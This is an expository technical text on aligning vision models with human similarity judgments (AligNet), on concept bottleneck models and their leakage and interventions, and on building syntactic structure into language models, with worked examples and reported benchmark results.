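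The table gives the ranges in the *Nature* article, along with the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model that accepts images and text.

| Triplets in Levels | Agreement between people | Students before AligNet | Students after AligNet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 61.92% | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.3% |
| Fine-grained | 65.92% | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 61.3% |
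| Class-boundary | 89.21% | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.9% |

Some of these figures seem to be errors. In the preprint's model-by-model results, a large vision transformer rose from 35.45% to 68.60% on coarse-grained triplets and from 93.67% to 94.24% on class-boundary triplets. The *Nature* article reports relative gains of 93.51% and 0.62% for this network, which match the preprint's scores but not the ranges in the article's own text. The preprint also gives the lowest fine-grained starting score as 40.75%, and it attributes the 65.70% to DINOv1, whereas the *Nature* article attributes it to a network trained on labels. These discrepancies don't affect the overall result.

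The coarse-grained scores after fine-tuning exceed the agreement between people because the researchers scored the models against majority answers. To measure agreement, they held out one of the five answers to a triplet and checked it against the majority of the other four. Suppose 60% of people would choose the bat, 30% the penguin and 10% the robin. If ties are broken at random, one person's answer matches the majority of four others about 51% of the time. A model that always chooses the bat matches the majority of five about 75% of the time, because it never gives one of the less common answers. AligNet's students are thus better than a typical person at predicting what a group will say. But a model could score higher on this test than the 61.92% agreement between people, so one that exceeds this figure may still have room to improve.

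This matters more for the fine-grained triplets, where the students remain below even the lower figure. The best student, DINOv1, scored 62.92% both before and after fine-tuning. Most of the others improved, which is somewhat surprising because the THINGS judgments compare different kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the human information about broad categories combined well with the small differences the teacher already represented. On class-boundary triplets, students that had been trained on ImageNet's labels had little room to improve, but the captioning network rose from 70.37% to 93.09%.

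On the coarse-grained triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than any of these students before fine-tuning but worse than all of them afterwards. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0%, 58.8% and 89.2% on the three kinds of triplet. The comparison is limited because the Gemini models had to name the odd one out in words, while the researchers read the students' choices from the distances between vectors. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

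The students' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three pairs, and used response times as a proxy for people's uncertainty. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between these measures was at most 0.18 before fine-tuning and, according to the main text, between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The preprint's supplement gives correlations close to 0.4 for coarse-grained triplets and close to 0.5 for class-boundary ones, so the exact size is unclear. Response time is also only a rough proxy, since its correlation with disagreement among participants was between 0.33 and 0.44, depending on the kind of triplet.

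Levels, like AligNet, uses photographs from ImageNet, so it is a better test of new judgments than of unfamiliar kinds of image. Older datasets with other photographs help to test the latter. Where people had arranged objects on a screen by similarity, AligNet raised the rank correlation between their similarities and those of one label-trained student from 0.06 to 0.75. Within single categories, AligNet improved agreement on animals and cars but had no clear benefit for fruits, furniture or vegetables, possibly because THINGS contains fewer of them.

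Fine-tuning helped some students more than others. The researchers also tried the affine transform alone on each student, leaving its weights unchanged. This raised the smaller SigLIP from 43.2% to 61.5% on THINGS, close to the 62.5% it reached with AligNet. A label-trained network of the same size rose from 34.9% to only 45.5% with the transform, but reached 60.5% with AligNet. Networks trained on images and text seem to already contain most of the information needed to predict human judgments, and a transform can extract it. In label-trained networks, more of that information is missing or in a form that a linear transform cannot recover.

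### Whether agreement with people improves generalization

Knowing how animals relate to one another should help a person learn about a new one, and the same could be true of a network. To test this, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations with only one labelled image per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. The largest gain was for DINOv2 on a dataset of pet breeds, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

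AligNet also helped when the test images differed from the training images. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on all four benchmarks, and those that started lowest generally improved the most. Every student also improved on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that image networks tend to misclassify. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, but some results remained low. A label-trained student reached 15.2% after AligNet, compared with 50% for a network of the same size trained on images and text without AligNet.

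The gains were smaller or absent for some of the strongest networks. SigLIP got slightly worse on images with noise or blur and on drawings and sculptures. Its successor, SigLIP2, changed little or got worse on such tests, although it still improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests.

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation between similarity to human representations and learning from a few examples. Models with representations very similar or very dissimilar to people's learned better than those in between. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this shape from information theory. It can arise for the same reason that a witness who always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as informative as one who always answers correctly, once the listener knows which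 kind of witness it is, while a witness who is right half the time is useless. They conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for learning from little data but not necessary. In their study, the highly aligned models also did better on natural adversarial images and under shifts in the data.

Comparing existing models cannot show that alignment causes these benefits, because the models can differ in many other ways. AligNet comes closer to an experiment because it compares the same network before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also transfers other information from the teacher, which is a stronger network than most of its students. A rise in accuracy could therefore have little to do with human judgments.

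Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how much the human judgments contribute by training students with *UnaligNet*, which repeats the AligNet procedure without the transform that fits the teacher to those judgments. These students showed most of AligNet's improvement in one-shot classification, and the researchers accept that the teacher and the distillation method account for a large part of the gain. AligNet was still better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small amount.

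Human judgments made a larger difference to agreement with people. On THINGS, a label-trained student's agreement rose from 34.9% to 47.5% with the unaligned teacher and to 60.5% with the aligned one, so about half of the improvement required no human judgments. For the captioning network on class-boundary triplets, training with the unaligned teacher produced about nine tenths of the improvement. DINOv2's agreement on coarse-grained triplets fell from 57.4% to 49.4% with the unaligned teacher but rose to 68.6% with the aligned one.

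The two versions also differed in which images they treated as similar. The researchers selected the 200 pairs of images on which AligNet and UnaligNet disagreed most, with each pair drawn from a single ImageNet category. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnaligNet's, and every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar. The result shows that training on human judgments moved the student towards similarity of meaning, but people who were free to consider colour or style might have agreed with AligNet less.

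The choice of triplets also mattered. When the researchers sampled three images completely at random, one-shot accuracy was substantially lower, even though the human-aligned teacher still supplied the labels. Using ImageNet's own categories instead of the clusters worked about as well. Fine-tuning directly on THINGS almost always reduced one-shot accuracy on ImageNet in the team's tests, and it even produced lower THINGS scores than AligNet. Lampinen and Greff attribute this failure to the small number of photographs, but AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of its images, or about 13,000. The random triplets and single answers in THINGS may therefore be part of the problem, as the team also suggests.

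The evidence that human judgments matter is less direct for BREEDS. Fine-tuning the original SigLIP-So400m on AligNet improved its results, although the labels came from a transformed version of the same network. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this to suggest that the human judgments matter more here than the teacher's other knowledge, but the extra training on clustered triplets might also have helped.

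As a further control, the researchers trained a vision transformer on AligNet alone, starting from random weights. It almost matched the other students on THINGS and did about as well on two of the BREEDS benchmarks. With one labelled example per category, however, it classified only about 27% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. In this case at least, similarity judgments close to people's were not enough for learning well from little data.

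## Making a model predict through named concepts

AligNet moves a network's vectors closer to human similarities, but the entries in those vectors still have no names. If the network mistakes a penguin for a seal, nobody can find the wrong entry and correct it. A *concept bottleneck model* allows such corrections because it first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether the animal has feathers, and then predicts its answer from them. Koh and colleagues described the design in 2020, in the paper that also introduced the species-level labels for CUB.

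The model has two parts. A *concept encoder* $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of scores $\hat c$, one for each concept. In the simplest version, each score estimates the probability that the concept applies. A *label predictor* $f$ then turns the scores into the answer, $\hat y=f(g(x))$. The predictor is often a single layer of weights, so a person can see how much each concept counts towards each answer.

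In an invented example, a model decides whether an animal is a bird from two concepts, "has feathers" and "flies":

$$P(\text{bird})=\sigma(6\,\hat c_{\text{feathers}}+2\,\hat c_{\text{flies}}-4),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For a photograph of a wet penguin, the encoder gives 0.3 for feathers and 0.1 for flying. The sum is −2 and the probability is about 0.12, so the model wrongly classifies the penguin as not a bird. The mistake comes from the feathers score, which is too low.

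Training uses two losses. The task loss $L_y$ compares the answer with the correct label, and the concept loss $L_c$ compares the scores with the concept labels $c$. *Joint* training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

$$L=L_y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,L_c\big(g(x),c\big)$$

*Sequential* training fits the encoder to the concept labels, freezes it, and then fits the predictor using the encoder's scores as input. *Independent* training fits the encoder the same way but fits the predictor using the true concept labels as input, so the predictor doesn't receive the encoder's scores until someone uses the finished model.

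In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) report that joint training gives the best answers, while independent training gives the most accurate concepts but worse answers. They also say that sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. This is odd because sequential and independent training produce the same encoder and can differ only in the predictor. On 15 CUB species, their independent model was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary network. Both used the smaller version of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text.

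All three methods need a concept label for every training example. *Post-hoc* models avoid most of this labeling by adding concepts to a network that is already trained. The developer keeps the network's weights fixed and finds, for each concept, a direction in its representation that separates examples with the concept from those without it. An input's position along that direction is its score for the concept, and only the label predictor needs training. *Label-free* models need no concept labels. A language model proposes the concepts, and CLIP scores each image by how closely its vector matches the vector for the concept's name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that this works only for concepts that people can put into words and that a general-purpose model understands, which rules out many specialized tasks.

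### Correcting a concept

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies and runs the label predictor again. If someone sets the penguin's feathers to 1, the sum in the example rises to 2.2 and the probability of "bird" to 0.90. A person can also intervene before the model makes any mistake. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, a radiologist who has noticed bone spurs can enter that fact before the model processes the X-ray.

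Replacing a concept's predicted value is harder when the predictor receives raw scores, before $\sigma$ converts them to probabilities. No finite raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so developers usually insert the 95th percentile of the concept's raw scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Other models represent each concept by a vector and swap one vector for another.

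It is hard to find out why an intervention fails on a real dataset, because nobody knows the true rule linking concepts to labels. Skirzyński and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks for which they set the rules themselves. In the first, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into Glorps and Drents. Five visible features, such as a round head, count equally towards "Glorp", pointy feet count more, and knees and elbows count against it. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the concept detectors detect knees no better than chance. An ordinary network reaches 88% accuracy on the sorting task.

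The researchers tried five lists of concepts. The table shows the accuracy of the standard model after they corrected its concepts with the true values, on robots where a correction was likely enough to change the answer. The last three rows use the label-free version.

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
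| Features an annotator would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same features, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Features proposed by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

With features from the true rule, a single correction is enough to overtake the ordinary network. (Even this list omits elbows, which is one reason why the model stays below the 99% that a model with every feature could reach.)

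With the annotator's list, the model never catches up. The training robots have only six of the ten kinds of foot, so the list has a concept for each of those six but none for "pointy". For the 40% of test robots with one of the other four kinds, all six foot concepts are correctly false, and no concept records whether their feet are pointy. Interventions can't add a missing concept, so even after all corrections the model is right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

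The results also depend on who makes the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80% of the time, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, and swapping only the two sets of answers about knees also swapped the results. More corrections were not always better, because one in five of the expert's answers was wrong. With features from the true rule, the expert raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept, but to only 86.0% by correcting all of them.

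Practitioners sometimes fix the sign of a weight to match what experts believe, but this can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. When the researchers forbade a negative weight for knees, training set the weight to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model no longer relied on a detector that was no better than guessing, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2. Uncorrected accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

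### When an answer depends on many concepts

The second benchmark asks whether a completed Sudoku is valid. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit once. These are 27 concepts, and the board is valid only if all of them are true. If the detectors make independent errors with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of at least one error on a valid board is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^{27}$$

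With $\epsilon=0.01$ this is 0.24, so detectors that are right 99% of the time misjudge about 24% of valid boards. They are less likely to misjudge an invalid board, because it breaks at least two of the rules, and if they miss one violation they can still catch another.

The errors that Skirzyński and colleagues measured were not independent. On sharp images, the detectors were right 97.5% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula for independent errors predicts an error on about half of the boards, but only 25% had one. One misread digit can affect its row, column and block together, so the errors fall on fewer boards. On images with a fifth of the resolution in each direction, detector accuracy dropped to 92.3%, and 59% of boards had an error.

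The researchers let a model leave uncertain boards to a person, who could check single rows, columns or blocks, and required 99% accuracy on the boards it decided alone. On sharp images, the standard bottleneck model decided 79.8% of boards without help, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck model had an advantage because its detectors combine digits by row, column and block, while the ordinary network used a general image architecture.

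The researchers measured the work saved by subtracting the share of concepts a person had to check from the share of boards the model decided. Allowing up to three checks per uncertain board raised this measure from 79.8% to 81.9%. Checking every concept on those boards lowered it to 74.5%, though this figure varied widely between runs. About 42% of the uncertain boards remained undecided even when all 27 concepts were correct. The learned predictor gave boards with two violations an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, so it had not learned that a single violation makes a board invalid.

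People already know this rule, and because a bottleneck model predicts from named concepts, they can build the rule in by hand as well as the concepts. In a separate test that gave the models the digits directly, the researchers made 30% of the training labels wrong. The model with the hand-written rule performed no worse, the one with a learned predictor dropped about five points, and an ordinary network dropped about twenty.

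### Leakage

The last three rows of the robot table still need explaining, because correcting a concept to its true value made those models worse. That should not happen if the models use each concept as its name suggests.

*Leakage* is information in a model's concept prediction beyond what the true concept carries. It can occur when the prediction is a score between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose an encoder gives "black wings" a score of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores are nearly right, so the concept loss is small, but the predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. Joint training favours such differences because they lower the task loss. A person who reads both scores as "yes" doesn't see the difference.

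In an example from Moreau and colleagues, a model that sorted news articles gave sports articles the highest scores for "athletic performance", as it should. But early in training, the scores for articles about food, music and technology also formed separate groups, although a recipe and a concert review don't differ in athletic content.

Measuring leakage requires two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of a label $Y$ is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

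$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If half of the animals in a collection are birds, the entropy of "bird or not" is 1 bit. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

Here $H(Y\mid C)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $C$ is known. Suppose that three quarters of the birds fly and a quarter of the other animals do. Learning whether an animal flies then changes the odds that it is a bird from even to three to one, for or against. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so "flies" carries 0.19 bits about the label.

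*Concept-task leakage*, as Moreau and colleagues calculate it, depends on how much more the predicted concept $\hat c_j$ carries about the label $Y$ than the true concept $c_j$ does. Call this difference $d_j$. A negative difference counts as zero, and a positive one is divided by the entropy of the label:

$$d_j=I(\hat c_j;Y)-I(c_j;Y),\qquad \text{CTL}_j=\frac{\max(0,d_j)}{H(Y)}$$

If the predicted concept carries 0.30 bits, the true one 0.20 bits and the label has an entropy of 1 bit, the leakage is 0.10. In other words, the prediction contains an extra tenth of all there is to know about the label. *Inter-concept leakage* applies the same idea to a pair of concepts, with the entropies of the two predictions in the denominator:

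$$d_{jk}=I(\hat c_j;\hat c_k)-I(c_j;c_k),\qquad \text{ICL}_{jk}=\frac{\max(0,d_{jk})}{\sqrt{H(\hat c_j)\,H(\hat c_k)}}$$

"Has feathers" and "has a beak" naturally go together, so their predictions should share some information. Only the excess counts as leakage.

These measures compare only the amount of information, not its content. A prediction that loses 0.1 bits of the true concept's information and gains 0.1 bits of other information has a concept-task leakage of zero. The values are also estimates, because there is no way to calculate the mutual information exactly for continuous scores.

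Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage in four architectures trained on the annotator's list of robot features, averaging over concepts or pairs of concepts. One was the standard model. The second was a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a learned vector, and the third was a probabilistic model, which gives each concept a distribution over vectors. The fourth was an energy-based model, which encodes the image once and uses this encoding to predict both the concepts and the label.

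| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The figures come from one training run of each model, so the order of the first three may not be reliable. The energy-based model's leakage score is near zero because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image encoding rather than from its concept predictions, so training does not push extra information into them. Retraining it without the concept losses raised its accuracy by 8 points. Low leakage therefore does not prove that a model uses its concepts.

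Interventions can reveal problems that these scores miss. To find out why corrections had harmed the label-free models, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to present or absent. This removed the exact scores without changing whether any concept was judged present. With concepts from the language model, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same as with the true values. With CLIP's labels, it fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. With features from the true rule, the standard model's accuracy did not change when it was given its own answers, but rose by 25.4 points with the true values. The researchers conclude that the label-free models had relied on information leaked through the exact scores. Part of the fall could also have come from the replacement values, which are close to the ends of each score's usual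 range.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. On 25 CUB species, a model trained on the workers' original answers improved from 39.6% to 70.6% when the researchers corrected every concept, while a label-free model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. This comparison also used only one run. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, the model trained on the clinicians' labels improved from 69.0% to 83.8% with corrections. The label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% with two corrections and ended at 68.8% with all of them.

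Because leakage has a formula, developers can also train a model to reduce it. Moreau and colleagues added a smooth version of concept-task leakage to the loss of a model that reads both text and images. On news articles from four sections, this reduced the leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. They also replaced the linear predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept, because training tends to put extra information into the concept scores when the predictor is too simple for the task. The model with both changes had the lowest concept-task leakage in seven of eight comparisons with other bottleneck models. On the news articles, it was also the only one that improved steadily as the researchers corrected more concepts. But its "true" concepts were similarity scores from other networks, so the results show agreement with those networks more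 than with people.

### Unfaithful without leaking

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Moreau and colleagues point out that faithfulness requires accurate concept detection as well as an absence of leakage. Post-hoc models are especially prone to inaccurate detection because their developers attach concept names to representations that training shaped for another purpose.

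Suppose a score named "has feathers" actually tracks the amount of sky in the photograph, and it carries 0.15 bits about the label while the true concept carries 0.20. The leakage is zero because the score carries less information than the concept, but it would still be false to say the model called the animal a bird because of its feathers. The experiments do not isolate a real case of this. In the tests by Moreau and colleagues, the label-free model had the largest concept-detection errors on every dataset, but it also leaked. The error measure was also somewhat unfair to this model, because its training objective rewards getting the pattern of scores right, not their size.

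Leakage measures also miss a shortcut that CUB's species-level labels allow in ordinary bottleneck models. If a network recognises a crow by its beak and outputs the standard crow attributes, its concept predictions carry exactly as much information about the species as the labels do, so measured leakage is zero even though the score for the wings did not depend on the wings.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

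*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the models' design. The concept loss requires $z_j$, the part of the representation for "black wings", to contain enough information to predict that concept, but it doesn't stop $z_j$ from containing more. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the whole image. An intervention then has no clear meaning, because setting $z_j$ to a standard value for "present" also overwrites whatever else it contained.

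Their remedy is the *minimal* concept bottleneck model, which adds a third term to the loss. This term penalizes $I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)$, the information that $z_j$ has about the image beyond the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling $z_j$ towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, with random noise added. The crow and the raven would then both have values around 3, and any small remaining difference would be hard to detect in the noise. An intervention also becomes well defined, since "present" now corresponds to a known value.

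If the remedy succeeds completely, the predictor knows nothing about the input except the listed concepts. This is harmless only if the list is *complete*, which means that the input has nothing to add about the label once the concepts are known:

$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$$

The annotator's list of robot features fails this condition because it omits foot shapes. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real lists fail it, since concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that leaks nothing must then be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model.

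Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends what he calls *benign leakage*, which has two conditions. The representation must contain, besides the concepts, a remainder that supplies the label information missing from the list. And the information about each concept must stay in its own part of the representation, so that an intervention changes the concept and leaves the remainder alone. To encourage this, he adds one more loss to training, the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

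$$L_{\text{int}}=L_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),y\big)$$

Under this loss, the predictor always finds the correct concepts where interventions put them. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that reading them there is simpler than learning a second copy elsewhere, and that training tends to find simpler solutions, so the rest of the representation will specialize in what the concepts leave out. He proves, under idealized assumptions, that the loss ensures the first condition, but he supports the second only with this hypothesis and some experiments.

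He tested it on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained with the additional loss, had 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concept scores. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the concepts, and it detected the concepts about as well. It also improved when someone corrected its concepts, but the same kind of model trained without the additional loss did not. In a more extreme test, he took an ordinary network with no concept loss and treated 22 of its units as if they were concept scores during training. The network became responsive to corrections. The units also came to track the concepts, and a bird with a given concept scored higher on the matching unit than a bird without it about 81% of the time.

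To test whether the leaky model predicts in the same way as a non-leaky one, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models. The leaky model therefore gives the most weight to mostly the same named concepts, but this does not show that those concepts decide the answer, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. Most of the 26 points of extra accuracy must come from something other than the 22 concepts.

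Results from other researchers on the robot benchmark provide a partial check. Skirzyński and colleagues trained their concept embedding model with random interventions, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an approximation to his loss. With the annotator's incomplete list, the model reached 85.8% without corrections, compared with 77.6% for the standard model, so information beyond the concepts helped. But perfect corrections added only about 2 points, and the model did not overtake the ordinary network. Its vectors contained the missing foot shape, though in a form the predictor hardly used for kinds of foot absent from training.

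Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete list of concepts leaves explanations partial whether or not a model leaks. That is true of explaining why the bird is a crow, but the concept values and weights of a strictly non-leaky model fully explain why it predicted "crow", because anyone who has them can work out the prediction, right or wrong. They can't do so if the sum also includes 500 unnamed values. A doctor who wants a good second opinion and can correct some of the concept values may accept a partial explanation, but an auditor who has to establish the grounds for a decision may not.

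The defence also leaves out the risk that leaked information includes shortcuts, on the grounds that all neural networks share this problem. But some people choose a bottleneck to prevent shortcuts. A list of concepts about fur, ears and teeth keeps a wolf classifier from using the snow behind the animal, provided that the scores contain only information about those concepts, but 500 unnamed values would let the classifier use the snow again.

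## Building linguistic structure into language learners

A concept bottleneck model needs concepts that people can list. Grammatical knowledge is harder to list. Most English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are here" without being able to state the rule that makes the verb plural. Linguists represent such knowledge with a *syntax tree*, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In the example, "the cabinet" is part of "to the cabinet", which is part of the subject, "the keys to the cabinet". The verb is plural because it agrees with the subject's main noun, "keys".

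A learner that has seen only "the key is here" and "the keys are here" could easily learn the wrong agreement rule. Both sentences fit the rule that the verb agrees with the subject's main noun, but they also fit the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. An *inductive bias* makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. People seem to have much better biases for language than networks do. A language model is a network that predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), language models need five to six orders of magnitude more data than people to reach human-level performance. Researchers have tried to close this gap by changing the models' architecture, training data or starting weights.

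### Generating a sentence together with its tree

A *recurrent neural network grammar* generates a sentence's words and its tree together, whereas an ordinary language model generates only the words. *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design, and *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) describes a simplified version with two actions, SHIFT and REDUCE. The model keeps a *stack* of vectors, adding and removing them only at the top. SHIFT generates a word and puts its vector on the stack. REDUCE replaces the top two vectors with one vector for the phrase they form. The model computes the probability of each action from the current stack.

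| Actions | Stack afterwards, top at the right |
|---|---|
| SHIFT "the", SHIFT "keys" | the · keys |
| REDUCE | [the keys] |
| SHIFT "to", SHIFT "the", SHIFT "cabinet" | [the keys] · to · the · cabinet |
| REDUCE | [the keys] · to · [the cabinet] |
| REDUCE | [the keys] · [to the cabinet] |
| REDUCE | [the keys to the cabinet] |

When the model has to produce the verb, the stack holds a single vector for the whole subject. "Cabinet", the last word, has no separate entry at the top of the stack, so it loses the advantage of being the nearest noun. The network must still learn to preserve the plural of "keys" when it combines vectors.

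The probability of a sentence $x$ together with a tree $z$ is the product of the probabilities of all the actions. To get the probability of the sentence alone, one has to add up all its possible trees:

$$p(x)=\sum_z p(x,z)$$

The seven-word sentence "the keys to the cabinet are here" has 132 possible trees in which every phrase has two parts, and a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. In practice, researchers estimate the sum over all trees from a sample of likely ones. Dyer and colleagues reported that their grammars predicted English and Chinese text better than the best recurrent networks without trees. They later fixed a bug in the step that combines vectors, which improved the results.

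Most current language models are transformers. To compute the vector at one position, a transformer takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones, a step called *attention*. Normally any earlier word can receive weight, so a model predicting the verb can use "cabinet" as easily as "keys". *Transformer Grammars* (2022) builds the tree into this architecture. The model generates words and phrase boundaries in one sequence. When a phrase closes, the model computes one vector for it, and a *mask* then gives the phrase's own words zero weight at later positions. When the model predicts the verb, it can use the subject only through the subject's single vector, much as in the stack.

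These designs have two drawbacks. Someone has to supply trees for training, unless the model also learns to infer them, as the 2019 version does. The restriction also discards information that the model may need for later text. If the next sentence is "It has oak doors", the model can connect "it" with the cabinet only to the extent that the vector for the whole phrase retains information about the cabinet.

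### Minimal pairs and the structural probe

The sentence about the keys also provides a test. A *minimal pair* consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one of them ungrammatical. A language model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

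Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" 0.03. It then gives "here" a probability of 0.010 after "are" and 0.015 after "is". The first five words contribute the same factor to both sentences, so they can be ignored. The model passes because the remaining product is higher for the grammatical sentence (0.06 × 0.010 = 0.0006) than for the ungrammatical one (0.03 × 0.015 = 0.00045). If "here" had a probability of 0.03 after "is", the ungrammatical sentence's product would be 0.0009 and the model would fail, even though it gave the right verb a higher probability. Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the verbs.

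BLiMP, the most common collection of minimal pairs, compares whole sentences and covers many kinds of grammatical rule. In one of its pairs, "Only Bill would ever complain" should score higher than "Even Bill would ever complain". A model that guesses scores 50%. The choice of pairs matters because a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun fails on "the keys to the cabinet are" but passes on "the key to the cabinet is".

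Minimal pairs don't show whether a model's representations contain anything like a tree. A *structural probe* looks for one in the distances between word vectors. It uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. "Cabinet" depends on "to", "to" on "keys" and "keys" on "are", so "cabinet" and "are" are three links apart although they are neighbours in the sentence. Let $d_T(i,j)$ be the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, and let $h_i$ be the network's vector for word $i$. The probe is a matrix $B$, and training on sentences with known trees chooses it to minimize

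$$\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\Big|$$

The distance is squared because plain distances cannot match most trees. For example, "keys" is linked to "the", "to" and "are", so each of these three words is one link from "keys" and two links from each of the others. No three points in space can have these distances, because every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of "keys". Squared distances can match the tree if each link is a step at right angles to all the others. Suppose $B$ places "are" at (0, 0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them.

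A good match means a linear map can recover the tree from the vectors, but as with any probe, the model may not use the tree. The distances also don't encode which of two linked words depends on the other.

### Training on brackets before text

*Pretraining* is a language model's main training on natural text. Hu and colleagues added a short phase before it, which they call *pre-pretraining*. In this phase, the model trains on strings from a *formal language*, a set of strings defined by an exact rule. They mainly used brackets, which can imitate links between words. In "the keys that the guard lost are here", the link between "guard" and "lost" lies inside the link between "keys" and "are", like the square brackets in ( [ ] ).

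In the formal language *k-Dyck*, which has $k$ types of bracket, every pair nests in this way. *k-Shuffle Dyck* also lets pairs cross, as in ( [ ) ], provided that each type balances on its own. Crossing links are rarer in human languages, but Swiss German has some. Although it sounds more complicated, k-Shuffle Dyck requires only a count for each type of bracket $a$:

$$\text{depth}_a(i)=\text{opening brackets of type }a\text{ up to }i\;-\;\text{closing ones up to }i$$

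A string is valid if no count ever drops below zero and every count ends at zero. Checking a k-Dyck string also requires knowing the order in which the brackets opened. Hu and colleagues predicted that the best formal language would have hierarchical links and a rule that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Theoretical work suggested that counting was such a rule.

They tested this by training a randomly initialized model on brackets, then continuing to train it on English web text as usual. Among models with 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers), those that began with 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck predicted English best. k-Dyck also helped, but beyond a certain point more training on brackets did harm. Strings that repeated their first half did not help, and random strings made the model worse. Strings with the same short-range statistics as k-Shuffle Dyck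 but without its rule were less useful, so the benefit depends at least partly on the rule.

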